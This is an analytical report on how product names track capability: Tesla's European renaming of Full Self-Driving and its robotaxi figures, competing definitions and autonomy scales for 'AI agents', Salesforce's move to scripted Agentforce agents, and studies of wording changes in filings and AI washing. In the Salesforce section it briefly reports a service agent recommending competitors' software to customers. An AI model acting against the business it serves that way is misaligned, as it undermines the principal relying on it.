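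Tesla changed the name of its software in Europe from "Full Self-Driving" to "Assisted Driving" late on 8 October 2026, according to *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“* (Schock, 2026). Carscoops' *Tesla Drops 'Full Self-Driving' Name For 'Assisted Driving' In Europe* found that the change covered Tesla's websites for Spain, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and other markets, and that Tesla had also updated its online owner's manuals. Germany's transport minister has supported EU-wide approval of the system since the talks that produced the new name. Eight EU countries had approved it by October, but EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, and officials had just postponed that vote from October to December.

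The German page is otherwise much the same as before. According to Lambert, it is a translation of the US page with the product name changed. Tesla kept the claim that the system is "7x safer" than human drivers, which is based, according to its footnote, on a comparison with an estimated US average. In April, Tesla had promised a later product called "Full Self-Driving (Unsupervised)" in the closing section of its European page.

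The European change is the clearest test of what a name reveals, because Schock found no confirmed change to the cars' software. A Dutch owner would have seen the name change overnight from "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to "Tesla Assisted Driving", while the car drove as before. In this case the name reflected what regulators would accept.

The comparison between Europe and the United States is less exact. When Dutch regulators approved the system in April, they emphasised that it was more restrictive than the US version and that a car with it "is not self-driving", Claims Journal reports. Still, the two versions are similar and both need supervision. The difference in restrictions hardly justifies calling the system "full self-driving" in the United States and "assisted driving" in Europe.

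### Versions, interventions and crashes

The first US customers received version 15 on 21 November 2026. Its new vision encoder, which turns camera images into information about the road, was trained on millions of internet videos. Tesla reports that the software is better at spotting potholes, small animals, signs and debris, avoids deep standing water, and drives at more suitable speeds in school zones and bad weather.

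Tesla's main claim for FSD v15 is a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, when a human must step in to prevent something serious. Nedelea objects in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla gives no starting figure and does not describe the driving conditions. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports Electrek's estimate that the new version would go roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which implies about 2,000 miles for the previous version.

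Individual drivers cannot check a rate of one critical intervention per 50,000 miles, because someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would expect only about one every four years. Nedelea describes a 25-minute drive by Sawyer Merritt, who found version 15 more cautious around pedestrians and saw it brake for a person he had not yet noticed. This is encouraging, but the drive was too short to test that rate. If critical interventions happen at random, testers would need to drive about 150,000 miles without one to be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than one in 50,000.

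The estimate also shows why a much better system can still need the word "Supervised". A million cars that each drove 1,000 miles a month would need about 20,000 critical interventions monthly. Not all of these interventions would prevent a crash, but a company that removed the driver would need another way to handle those situations.

Crash counts are less encouraging and harder to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. The total covers both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. It would rise if more owners used the software, even if each mile became safer, so it is weak evidence of a trend without the miles driven. Single failures can still reveal a weakness. In August, a driver reported that version 14.3.7 failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly hit a train (Lambert,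 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*).

Tesla says on its US page that cars have seven times fewer major and minor collisions when the software is engaged. All such figures for customers' cars describe the software together with a person who is supposed to correct it. Even if they are accurate, they don't show how safely the car would drive alone. Tesla's robotaxis provide better evidence of that.

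### Driving without supervision in late 2026

Tesla began its robotaxi service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised Model Y cars. By December 2026 the fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, according to a tracking website that Kothari cites. The fleet includes the Cybercab, a two-door car without a steering wheel or pedals, which carries passengers in Austin and Dallas and is due to start in Miami on 10 December. Nobody inside a Cybercab can drive it, so if nobody is driving it remotely either, its service is much stronger evidence of unsupervised driving than any product name.

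The service still covers a small area. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that in October it ran in six US metropolitan areas, mostly in limited zones, on low-speed routes and largely away from highways. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car still had a safety driver. Lambert attributes this to Tesla's unwillingness to give California the data the state requires from companies that operate more than driver assistance. If he is right, the safety drivers there partly reflect the rules and Tesla's response to them, so their presence is weak evidence about the software.

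Tesla's mileage figures grew quickly, and the company then changed their label from "unsupervised" to "autonomous". In July it reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), a phrase that leaves Tesla to decide which incidents count. Six weeks later the total had reached one million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), and by 21 October it was nearly two million. On 2 December Tesla announced more than ten million "autonomous" miles.

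Kothari could not establish whether the December figure includes supervised rides, or testing from before paid rides began. There is some reason to suspect that it does, because the robotaxis added only about 20,000 unsupervised miles a day between early September and 21 October. To reach ten million unsupervised miles by 2 December, they would have had to add about 190,000 a day, nine times as many. That is possible, since it comes to about 150 miles a day for each of 1,300 vehicles, but a forecaster should not put the two totals on one graph until Tesla explains what "autonomous" covers.

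Waymo, the market leader, had passed 200 million autonomous miles by August. Its first ten million took ten years, so Tesla's early growth looks faster even if some of Tesla's miles were supervised.

Private owners still have to supervise the software. Musk says version 15 also runs in the robotaxis, but Schock (2026), in *FSD 15 ist da*, found no mention of autonomous driving in the release notes. The same version can therefore be "Supervised" in a customer's car and "unsupervised" in a robotaxi. The robotaxi stays within chosen zones and belongs to a fleet that Tesla manages, so the difference in label reflects where the car drives and who is responsible for it, as well as what the software can do.

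On Tesla's October earnings call, shareholders asked when unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said the second quarter of 2027. He said owners would begin by adding their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet, so a privately owned car would drive itself only where the robotaxis already operate. Lambert contrasts this with the car Musk had offered since 2016, whose owner could sleep in the back on the way to any destination. Tesla could meet the new date without delivering most of what was originally promised.

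Tesla said in October that customers might receive the first Cybercabs by the end of 2026. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, objected that buyers could not use them, because the car has no controls and private owners do not yet have software that drives without supervision. Selling the Cybercab to customers would therefore not show that it can drive them, even though it has no steering wheel.

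### The dispute over what Tesla promised

Tesla's defence is that the name describes where the product is heading, and that drivers are told plainly what it does now. On its US page, Tesla tells them that the software does not make the car autonomous or replace them as the driver, and that they must not become complacent. Drivers also go through user agreements before they can switch it on. Tesla says future features depend on further development and regulatory approval, as Musk did in 2016. The robotaxis also support this defence by showing that the company is still working towards the goal in the name.

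Critics answer that customers paid up to $15,000 for a package on the understanding that it would become autonomous. Tesla later attached the same name to a supervised system. Electrek suggests this may be one of the biggest cases of false advertising ever. InsideEVs adds that many uninformed people still assume Teslas can drive themselves, which suggests the warnings have not fully corrected the impression left by the name.

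The software's price supports the critics to some extent. Musk had said the price would rise as the software approached autonomy, and it did rise for a while. By September 2025 it was $7,000 below its 2023 high. But the cuts began around the time Tesla's car sales started to decline, so they may reflect weak demand for the cars more than doubts about the software.

Tesla's defence is stronger for the name than for the hardware. A name can express an ambition, and an owner who read the warnings knew that the car could not yet drive itself. But the 2016 announcement was a factual claim about equipment already in the cars. Tesla has since confirmed that the vehicles it built between 2016 and 2023 do not have the hardware for unsupervised driving, so a software update alone cannot give those owners what they paid for. Musk has discussed replacing the computers, but in September 2025 Electrek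 found no concrete plan to do it. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that on the October 2026 call, Tesla skipped a question about these upgrades that was among the five shareholders most wanted answered.

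## The label "AI agent" and the products sold under it

Carmakers that claim a level of automation refer to a published standard. Software companies that sell "AI agents" have no such standard, so each can decide what the term means.

### What "agent" has meant

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that computer scientists have used "agent" in different ways since the 1970s. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) takes one of the broadest definitions from a standard AI textbook, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. This definition includes thermostats. Older research also recognised "reactive" agents, which follow fixed rules for each situation. A customer service bot that works through a decision tree is an agent in that sense.

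Leading AI companies also disagree on the definition. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which requires a large language model (LLM) to direct its own process and choice of tools. A program that files invoices overnight from a fixed script could meet OpenAI's definition, which is about the result, but not Anthropic's, because no LLM controls the steps.

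Lassiter and Bent treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree and divide it into five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency of memory and intent over time. A system can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it might use dozens of tools but remember nothing from the day before. None of the dimensions has an obvious threshold at which a system becomes an agent.

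Researchers can still separate agents from other products for a particular purpose. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this to choose 30 prominent products to document in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Each product had to do most of a task independently, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, be able to change things on a computer, and cope with vague requests. They don't offer these thresholds as a definition of "agent", but a forecaster could reuse them.

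Microsoft's customer service software already used "agent" for human staff, so Microsoft announced that "AI agent" would from then on refer only to autonomous agents and that it would call the humans "customer service representatives". It also renamed a feature from "Agent Scripts" to "Scripts". These changes are almost no evidence of what Microsoft's AI can do. They also make counting the word "agent" in Microsoft's manuals a misleading way to measure the spread of AI agents, because in older manuals the word often means a person.

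### Five levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to work without the user. They name each of their five levels of autonomy after the role left to the user. To illustrate the levels, they imagine an agent whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent has the same model and tools at every level.

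| Level | User's role | How the research gets done | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | Full control throughout |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide the work | Edit the plan or take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking for preferences and expertise | Request changes |
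| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it needs a password or a sign-off | Approve, reject or remove an obstacle |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Read the logs or switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, because the model and tools stay the same when the level of autonomy changes. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can have high autonomy if it runs unattended on simple jobs, such as a stream of calculations. A high autonomy level therefore doesn't prove that an agent is capable, much as with the SAE levels for cars.

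The separation is less complete in practice. Any developer can remove the user from the process, but the agent will be useful without one only if it is good enough. Feng and colleagues propose a test for autonomy, an "assisted evaluation", that reflects this. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and it counts as Level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, the user gives approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. An agent will fail the first round if it has to wait for permission, however capable it is, or if it makes too many mistakes. The result therefore depends on the agent's design, its ability and the success rate the tester chose. This helps forecasters because a developer cannot earn a high level simply by declaring it.

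Feng and colleagues also suggest that a third party could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment. If such certificates were public, they would provide a dated reason for each change, which product names do not.

### Capability and permission

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues, engineers at ExxonMobil, use separate scales to grade what an agent can do (C1 to C5) and what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5). Reviewers assess capability first, which sets the highest permission available. They then lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, where a person starts every task, the developers have to redesign the system.

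Zheng and colleagues say the five-level scheme describes human roles clearly but gives no explicit way to assess an agent's capabilities or the consequences of its mistakes. Their objection about capabilities is the weaker of the two, because an assisted evaluation does measure how much help an agent needs.

Two of ExxonMobil's systems show the difference between the scales. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole job, which makes it C4, but the company runs it at A3, under supervision, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is C3, but ExxonMobil only lets it give advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

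Zheng and colleagues expect permissions to be both raised and lowered. If ExxonMobil limited the data system to the role of adviser, an outsider might conclude that the system had failed, even if its software had not changed. A low level of permission is therefore weak evidence of low capability, though reliable work at a high level is much better evidence of high capability.

The numbers also mean different things on different scales. Gartner (2026) has four levels: observe, advise, act with approval, and act autonomously. An agent that needs a person's approval for every action is at Level 3 of 4 on Gartner's scale and fits A3 of 5 on ExxonMobil's, but it is probably at Level 1 of 5 on the scale from Feng and colleagues. A company that raised its agent from "Level 1" to "Level 3" might only have switched scales.

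### Gartner's estimates

In June 2025, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agent vendors are genuine, and forecast that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Gartner sells research and advice to executives and technology providers, so its customers include both buyers and sellers of agents.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, then Gartner's 130 genuine vendors are no more than 6.5% of the total. But Gartner did not name the 130 in its announcement or explain what test they had passed, so nobody outside the firm can check the figure or tell how many vendors would pass today.

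Gartner also gave no method for its cancellation forecast. The announcement included a poll of 3,412 people who attended a webinar in January 2025, but the poll was about investment. In it, 19% said their organisations had invested significantly in agentic AI and 42% said they had invested conservatively. Gartner expected cancellations because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls, so a project could be cancelled for its cost even if the agent worked well.

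The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often companies cancel other new software projects. Gartner described most agentic projects at the time as early experiments or proofs of concept, and companies run experiments partly to learn which ideas to drop. Press coverage left out some of this context. TechCentral.ie's *Gartner* (2025) put the forecast in the present tense, with the headline claim that almost half of agentic AI projects "flop".

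The deadline is still a year away. The nearest measured figures come from Gartner (2026), which surveyed 782 leaders of IT infrastructure and operations in late 2025. They reported that 28% of AI uses in their area fully succeeded, 20% failed outright, and about half fell in between. The survey covered AI in general, and failure is not the same as cancellation, so the results neither support nor undermine the 40% forecast.

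Gartner's more optimistic forecasts depend heavily on the choice of term. In June 2025 it predicted that 33% of enterprise software applications would include "agentic AI" by 2028. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that up to 40% of enterprise applications would include "task-specific AI agents" by 2026. The forecasts can both be right, because in the August announcement Gartner treats an assistant as an agent once it has gained specialised abilities for a task, which is easier than pursuing complex business goals autonomously. But a reader who took the two terms as synonyms would think that progress had accelerated enormously between the two forecasts.

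In May 2026 Gartner predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would "demote or decommission" autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after something went wrong in production. The forecast resembles the earlier one but counts enterprises, not projects. A company with 50 agents that reduced the autonomy of one would presumably count, so the forecast could come true even if nearly all agents continued unchanged. Gartner also blamed only poor controls this time, whereas in 2025 it had blamed immature models too. Because a company can only demote an autonomous agent it has already deployed, even this pessimistic forecast implies that agents have moved well beyond the experiments of 2025.

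### Salesforce adds a script

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, announced its Agentforce product in September 2024. Salesforce (2024) described autonomous agents that would build "action plans for any task" and carry them out without human intervention, "like a self-driving car". Its customer service agent would work "without preprogrammed scenarios". The announcement had some support from an early customer, the publisher Wiley, which reported a more than 40% increase in case resolution and better performance than its old chatbot.

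Salesforce also called copilots outdated, although one part of Agentforce was its own Einstein Copilot under a new name. According to the announcement, Salesforce had upgraded Copilot so that it could retrieve data, plan and act. CX Today's *Salesforce Bids Farewell to Einstein Copilot, Now It’s Just Another Agent* reported in January 2025 that users now saw the name "Agentforce (Default)", and that Salesforce had confirmed the functionality had not changed. Both statements can be true if the upgrade came before the new name reached customers. The renaming therefore doesn't prove agent washing, but it isn't evidence of progress that month either.

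The larger change came in October 2025, when *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025) presented a language in which Salesforce's customers can specify exactly what an agent must do. Winkelmeyer explained that refunds and loan applications have to follow "strict, sequential, and predictable steps". The new version became generally available in February 2026.

Salesforce openly describes the old design's flaws in its technical documentation. The LLM made every decision as it went, so it could handle the same request differently each time. The agent kept no lasting record of earlier steps and could send customers back to steps they had already completed. Salesforce now advises designers to write a step as ordinary code whenever they can express it as a rule, and to reserve the LLM for conversation and judgement.

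In the same documentation, Salesforce renames "topics" as "subagents". A topic was a block of instructions and actions for one kind of task. The new name suggests more independence, even though Salesforce was moving decisions out of the LLM and into code at the time. Salesforce did this relabeling openly, announcing the new term in a note at the top of the page.

Some commentators saw the scripts as a surrender, especially after The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that Salesforce executives trusted LLMs less than they had a year earlier. *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* dismisses that reading as a misunderstanding of business software. Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine* concedes that scripts "may sound like a step backward", but argues that they make agents dependable enough to use and that designers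 can loosen them as agents prove reliable.

An executive quoted by the trade site Salesforce Ben said that 90% consistency is not acceptable in finance or healthcare. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will still complete a ten-step process correctly only about 90% of the time, if its errors are independent.

Rules can also cause failures. One of Salesforce's service agents began to recommend competitors' software to customers. When the company told it never to mention another company's product, it became useless to people who wanted to connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. The company solved the problem with a looser instruction to act in the customer's interest while remaining a Salesforce employee.

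The scripts are good evidence that the LLMs of 2024 and 2025 could not reliably follow long business procedures by themselves. Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* reports this problem in the company's first deployments, and a seller of agents has little reason to invent it. The scripts are weaker evidence about newer models, because code is also cheaper, faster and easier to audit than an LLM. A bank would want its transfer limits in code even if the model never made a mistake.

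### Scoring Agentforce against the five levels

A bank transfer example in Salesforce's documentation shows what people have to do, which can be compared with the launch wording. The customer must give the two accounts and the amount, and the agent asks for anything that is missing. Code then checks the amount against the transfer limit. If the amount exceeds the limit, the customer must choose between sending the maximum, splitting the transfer and contacting support. The platform hides the transfer action from the LLM until the checks are complete, so the agent cannot send the money early, whatever the customer types.

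| | Launch announcement, 2024 | Bank transfer, 2026 documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Who plans the steps | The agent | The designer, in code |
| What the customer must do | Make a request | Supply the details; choose what to do if the amount is too high |
| Level (Feng and colleagues) | 5, or 4 on a careful reading | 4 |

A careful reader would have placed Agentforce at Level 4 at launch, because Salesforce said it could hand over to an employee, and a Level 5 agent gives the user no way to step in. A reader who considered only the claim that the agent needs no human intervention might have chosen Level 5. The bank transfer is also Level 4, because the customer is needed only to supply missing information or get past an obstacle. The launch claim and the bank transfer therefore differ by at most one level.

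This makes the label look more accurate than it was, because the levels measure only how much the user has to do. The designer, whom the customer never sees, does the planning instead of the agent. The designer also has to prevent mistakes that an independent worker would avoid without help. For instance, an LLM may repeat the same action indefinitely unless the script disables that action after it has run.

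On ExxonMobil's capability scale, C4 requires an agent to plan several steps towards a goal. Zheng and colleagues kept their engineering assistant at C3 partly because it follows an established workflow. By that reasoning, the launch wording implies C4, but the scripted bank transfer demonstrates C3 at most and does not show what the model could do without the script.

Staufer and colleagues deal with the same problem by scoring business agents twice, once for design and once for operation. People typically work at Levels 1 to 2 when designing an agent, and the finished agent often runs at Levels 3 to 5. A forecaster scoring a product page should likewise record both who plans the work and how much the end user does.

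### Labels that became true

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A company that advertised such an agent in 2024 was overstating what it had, but the same advertisement would often be accurate now. Gartner's complaint in June 2025 that models could not pursue complex goals or follow nuanced instructions over time is also out of date for much of software development.

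Developers are also designing agents to work with less supervision. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator at Level 2 in 2025. Staufer and colleagues put the company's ChatGPT Agent at Levels 2 to 4 and browser agents at Levels 4 to 5, and found that two of the five browser agents gave users no way to intervene once a task had begun. The home page of the AI Agent Index describes autonomy levels as rising. Its ratings run to the end of 2025 and come from public documents, not from tests of the agents, so they are better evidence of what developers intend than of how often the agents succeed.

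Agents can also fail to use the autonomy they have. In early 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (*Agents of Chaos*) gave agents their own computers, email accounts and the means to schedule their own work. The agents rarely used these to act independently and usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of the result, but the pattern continued after the researchers repaired it. One agent did spend hours setting up an email service, researching providers and correcting its own wrong assumptions. When ordinary agents got stuck during setup, the researchers turned to specialised coding agents, which usually did better. The label "autonomous" may therefore be accurate for an agent's programming well before it is accurate for its office work.

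Many false "agent" labels can become true at about the same time. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index depend on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. When one of these models improves, a vendor whose "agent" was little more than a chatbot may be able to sell a real one within weeks, under the same name. Gartner's count of 130 real agent vendors could have grown to several hundred as a result. Forecasters who keep a list of inflated agent labels should retest the products after each major model release.

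## How changes of wording are detected and what they have predicted

A forecaster can detect a relabeling by comparing two dated copies of the same text. Finding out what relabelings predict requires following many products for years. Most of the evidence comes from company filings, clinical trials and share prices, and only a little of it concerns AI.

### Keeping a record

A good record covers product pages, manuals, terms of sale and filings with regulators. Product pages are the most urgent to save, because a company can replace them overnight. The Internet Archive keeps old copies of many web pages, but it visits at irregular intervals and may miss the version that matters. Filings are easier to recover later, since the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) keeps them in a public database.

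Each saved copy needs to be labeled with its date, country and language, since Tesla's names have varied with all three. Saved copies can only narrow a change down to an interval. If the copy from 1 March has the old name and the copy from 1 April has the new one, the company made the change between those dates.

Programs such as "diff", or the document comparison in Microsoft Word, mark every word that a company has added or removed. Running them on footnotes and definitions too can help catch redefinitions.

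The next step is to code each change, which means describing it in fixed categories. The table does this for five changes by Tesla and Salesforce.

| Change | Kind | Direction of the claim | Announcement | Compelled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Full Self-Driving Beta" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", 2024 | Qualifier | Mixed | Release notes | No, though officials had objected to Tesla's branding |
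| "FSD" in Tesla's pay award, 2025 | Redefinition | Weaker | Proposal to shareholders | No |
| End of "Autopilot", 2026 | Name withdrawn | Weaker | Public order from California | Yes, in California |
| Salesforce's "topics" to "subagents" | New name | Stronger | Note at the top of the page | No |
| "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, 2026 | New name | Weaker | Statement by a German ministry | Unclear |

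Some of these entries are open to dispute. Tesla offered the European name during talks about approval, so people might disagree about whether the change was compelled or voluntary. Two people should therefore code every change independently, ideally before they know whether the company delivered what it promised under the old label, because hindsight may influence them.

Simple percentages overstate how well two coders agree, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two coders judge whether each of 50 changes weakened a claim, and they agree on 42, or 84%. If each coder answers "weaker" 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which is only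 moderate agreement.

### Measuring how much a text has changed

Nobody can read thousands of documents side by side, so researchers calculate how similar two versions are. The simplest measure is Jaccard similarity. It is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in both texts together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If "self-driving" counts as two words, "Full Self-Driving Capability" and "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" share three of their five distinct words ("full", "self" and "driving"), so their Jaccard similarity is 0.6. If it counts as one word, they share two of four, and the similarity is 0.5. Scores are therefore comparable only when all phrases are split into words by the same rules.

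The score measures the size of a change but not its direction or importance. "Full Self-Driving Capability" also scores 0.6 against "Full Self-Driving (Unsupervised)", which is a far stronger claim. Tesla's change from "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe scores only 1/6, or about 0.17, although the car drove as before. The pay award that redefined "FSD" left the name unchanged, so it scores 1. Similarity scores are therefore good for finding documents worth a closer look, but a person still has to read them.

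A second measure, cosine similarity, takes account of how often each word occurs. It treats each text's word counts as a vector, multiplies the two counts for each word, adds up the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. For the two Tesla names above, it is 3 / (2 × 2), or 0.75. Minimum edit distance is the smallest number of operations that would turn one text into the other. A fourth measure counts the words in all the additions, deletions and changes and adjusts for the size of the documents.

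### Changes in company filings

According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), the first solid evidence that wording can predict share prices came in 2007, when a study found that pessimistic coverage in The Wall Street Journal predicted short-term pressure on prices. The best-known study of changed wording is *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020), which used the annual and quarterly reports that US companies must file with the SEC.

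Cohen and colleagues compared each filing from 1995 to 2014 with the one for the same period a year earlier, using all four measures. Every month they ranked companies by similarity and divided them into fifths. They calculated the return to an investor who bought shares in the fifth whose reports had changed least and bet against the fifth whose reports had changed most, holding each position for three months.

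One of their examples is Baxter, a medical products company. In its 2008 report, Baxter warned of possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump. In its 2009 report, it warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments", and mentions of the pump rose from 28 to 79. Baxter's share price did not react when the company filed the 2009 report in February 2010. It fell by more than 20% around late April and early May, when The New York Times reported a regulatory crackdown and then a recall. The two warnings have a Jaccard similarity of 0.75, so by this measure Baxter changed its sentence less than Tesla changed its product name.

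Among all companies, those that changed their reports the most had lower returns afterwards. Finance researchers express such differences in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

| Reports compared | Monthly return gap in favour of companies that changed least |
|---|---|
| Whole reports, basic portfolios | 18 to 58 basis points |
| Risk Factors section, highest result | 188 |
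| Risk Factors section, 2003 to 2014 only | 56 to 111 |
| Reports that explicitly compare results with earlier periods | 9 |
| Reports without such comparisons | 53 |

The abstract's headline figure, up to 188 basis points a month, comes from the Risk Factors section alone, where companies list what could go wrong. It is also the highest of 120 results for different sections, similarity measures, weightings and adjustments for risk. Cohen and colleagues describe their results for individual sections as suggestive, not definitive. The *Internet Appendix for “Lazy Prices”* limits the Risk Factors test to 2003 to 2014 and reports a much smaller, though still large, gap of 56 to 111 basis points after adjusting for five common risk factors.

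The basic portfolios are a better guide to the typical effect. Their range is 18 to 58 basis points in the March 2019 revision. Both ends come from the measure that counts changed words. The low figure is calculated with every company weighted equally and is not statistically distinguishable from zero, while the high figure is calculated with more weight on large companies and an adjustment for risk. Some summaries give the range as 18 to 55, including LeCompte's *Beware Changes in Firm Financial Reporting Practices?*, which covers a February 2018 draft.

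Companies that had changed their reports more also had lower operating income, net income and sales two quarters later. They were more likely to report earnings below expectations. The evidence that changes predict bankruptcy is weaker. Cohen and colleagues call it only suggestive in the body of the working paper, although the published abstract lists bankruptcies among the outcomes that changes predict.

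The direction of a change in wording also matters. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone, which explains why a measure that ignores direction could still predict bad news. The 14% that were positive predicted higher returns. In a later study of positive language alone, described in Quantpedia's *The Positive Similarity of Company Filings and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, the companies that changed it most outperformed those that changed it least by 0.41% a month.

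This pattern may not carry over to product pages. Shareholders often sue companies for leaving out bad news, so companies have a strong reason to add a warning to their filings as soon as they see trouble. They have no similar reason to add one to an advertisement, so forecasters should expect changes on a product page to lean towards good news, and should pay more attention when a company weakens a claim there without being told to.

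### Why nobody reacted at first

Share prices barely moved when companies filed the changed reports, then fell over the following months as the bad news reached investors in other ways. Cohen and colleagues conclude that most investors did not compare the new text with the old.

Download records from the SEC's website support this explanation. The shares of companies that had made large changes fell by about 0.2% within three days of filing when investors had downloaded both years' reports, but there was no clear immediate reaction when they had not. The gap in later returns was also much smaller among companies whose reports explicitly compared results with earlier periods, perhaps because those companies had already drawn attention to the differences.

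This suggests that quiet changes of wording can give forecasters information that others have missed, but that the advantage shrinks once many people compare versions.

The data end in 2014, and it is uncertain whether the result has held up since. LeCompte points out that the returns leave out trading costs, and that trying several similarity measures makes the best one look better than it is. In a test on the trading site QuantConnect, Sun found that a strategy based on the study beat a fund that tracks the US market, after adjusting for risk, between January 2020 and June 2026. But Sun only bought shares in companies whose wording had changed little. Most of the original effect, and all of the lasting part, came from betting against companies whose wording had changed a lot, so Sun's test is weak evidence that the effect has survived.

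Traders acting on changed wording could also have eliminated the returns, even if such changes still predict later profits. The link to profits matters more to someone forecasting technology, and it should be tested separately on recent filings.

### More talk about AI, and a smaller share about using it

In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) used text analysis to study what companies wrote about AI in about 33,000 filings from 2017 to 2025. The companies had all been in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at some point in that period. A keyword search found 26,279 passages about AI. A passage counted as "operational" only if the company named an AI technology and its purpose, and said that it was already using the technology itself or had finished putting it in place.

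| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.31 | 185.38 | 6.3 times |
| Passages on AI in use per 100 filings | 7.55 | 24.94 | 3.3 times |
| Share of AI passages that describe AI in use | 25.76% | 13.45% | Down 12.31 points |

Treating mentions of AI as a measure of its use would overestimate the growth in reported use almost twofold. About 89% of the extra passages described something other than use. This growth was in a mixed category of general discussion, warnings about risk and passages too vague to classify, while the shares describing plans and pilot projects hardly changed.

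The share fell through dilution, meaning that reports of real use more than tripled but other talk about AI grew faster. Karasan distinguishes this from displacement, in which general talk replaces reports of real use and those reports become rarer in absolute terms. A forecaster who looked only at the falling share might wrongly conclude that companies were giving up on AI.

Dilution does not prove AI washing. A bank that warns investors about AI-assisted fraud adds a passage unrelated to its own use of AI, and the warning may be sound. The study also measures what companies report rather than what they do, and several passages can describe the same system.

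The annotation also has weaknesses. A small language model classified all the passages and missed almost half of those that described AI in use. Karasan corrected the totals with a sample of 1,000 passages that a person had checked, which raised the overall share of passages describing AI in use from 11.60% to 16.53%. But an AI-assisted review then changed some of that person's answers for 68 of the first 200 passages, and the records don't show whether AI also helped with corrections to the other 800. A second set of answers, covering 300 passages, began as a copy of the first, so it can't show whether two people working independently would agree. The reported margins of error account for sampling error but not for mistakes in the answers.

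These problems make the exact percentages uncertain. They threaten the main finding less, because the share also fell by about half in the uncorrected model's results. An error would have to affect the two periods very differently to produce the whole decline.

### A detector for AI washing

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, tried to identify exaggeration directly. Their system extracts specific claims about AI from Chinese companies' reports and checks them against the companies' images and videos, along with data on patents, hiring, research spending and computing equipment. One manufacturer claimed to have fully deployed AI to detect defects on all 12 of its production lines, but its video showed a person inspecting the parts that the AI had flagged. The company also had no recent AI patents or job advertisements for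 AI specialists.

The system's F1 score on the main test was 0.882. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. How much the score means depends on where the "true" cases came from.

Wen and Guo first flagged a company as a suspect in any quarter when it was in the top 25% of its industry for talk about AI and the bottom 25% for investment in AI. Six experts then reviewed 6,000 of the 21,847 suspected cases, plus 2,000 others for comparison, and agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.81). Wen and Guo then compared the labels with Chinese enforcement records. The detector receives data on AI investment similar to the data behind the rule, so some of its success may come from reproducing the rule. Without those data it scored 0.818, which is lower but still better than the older systems in the comparison.

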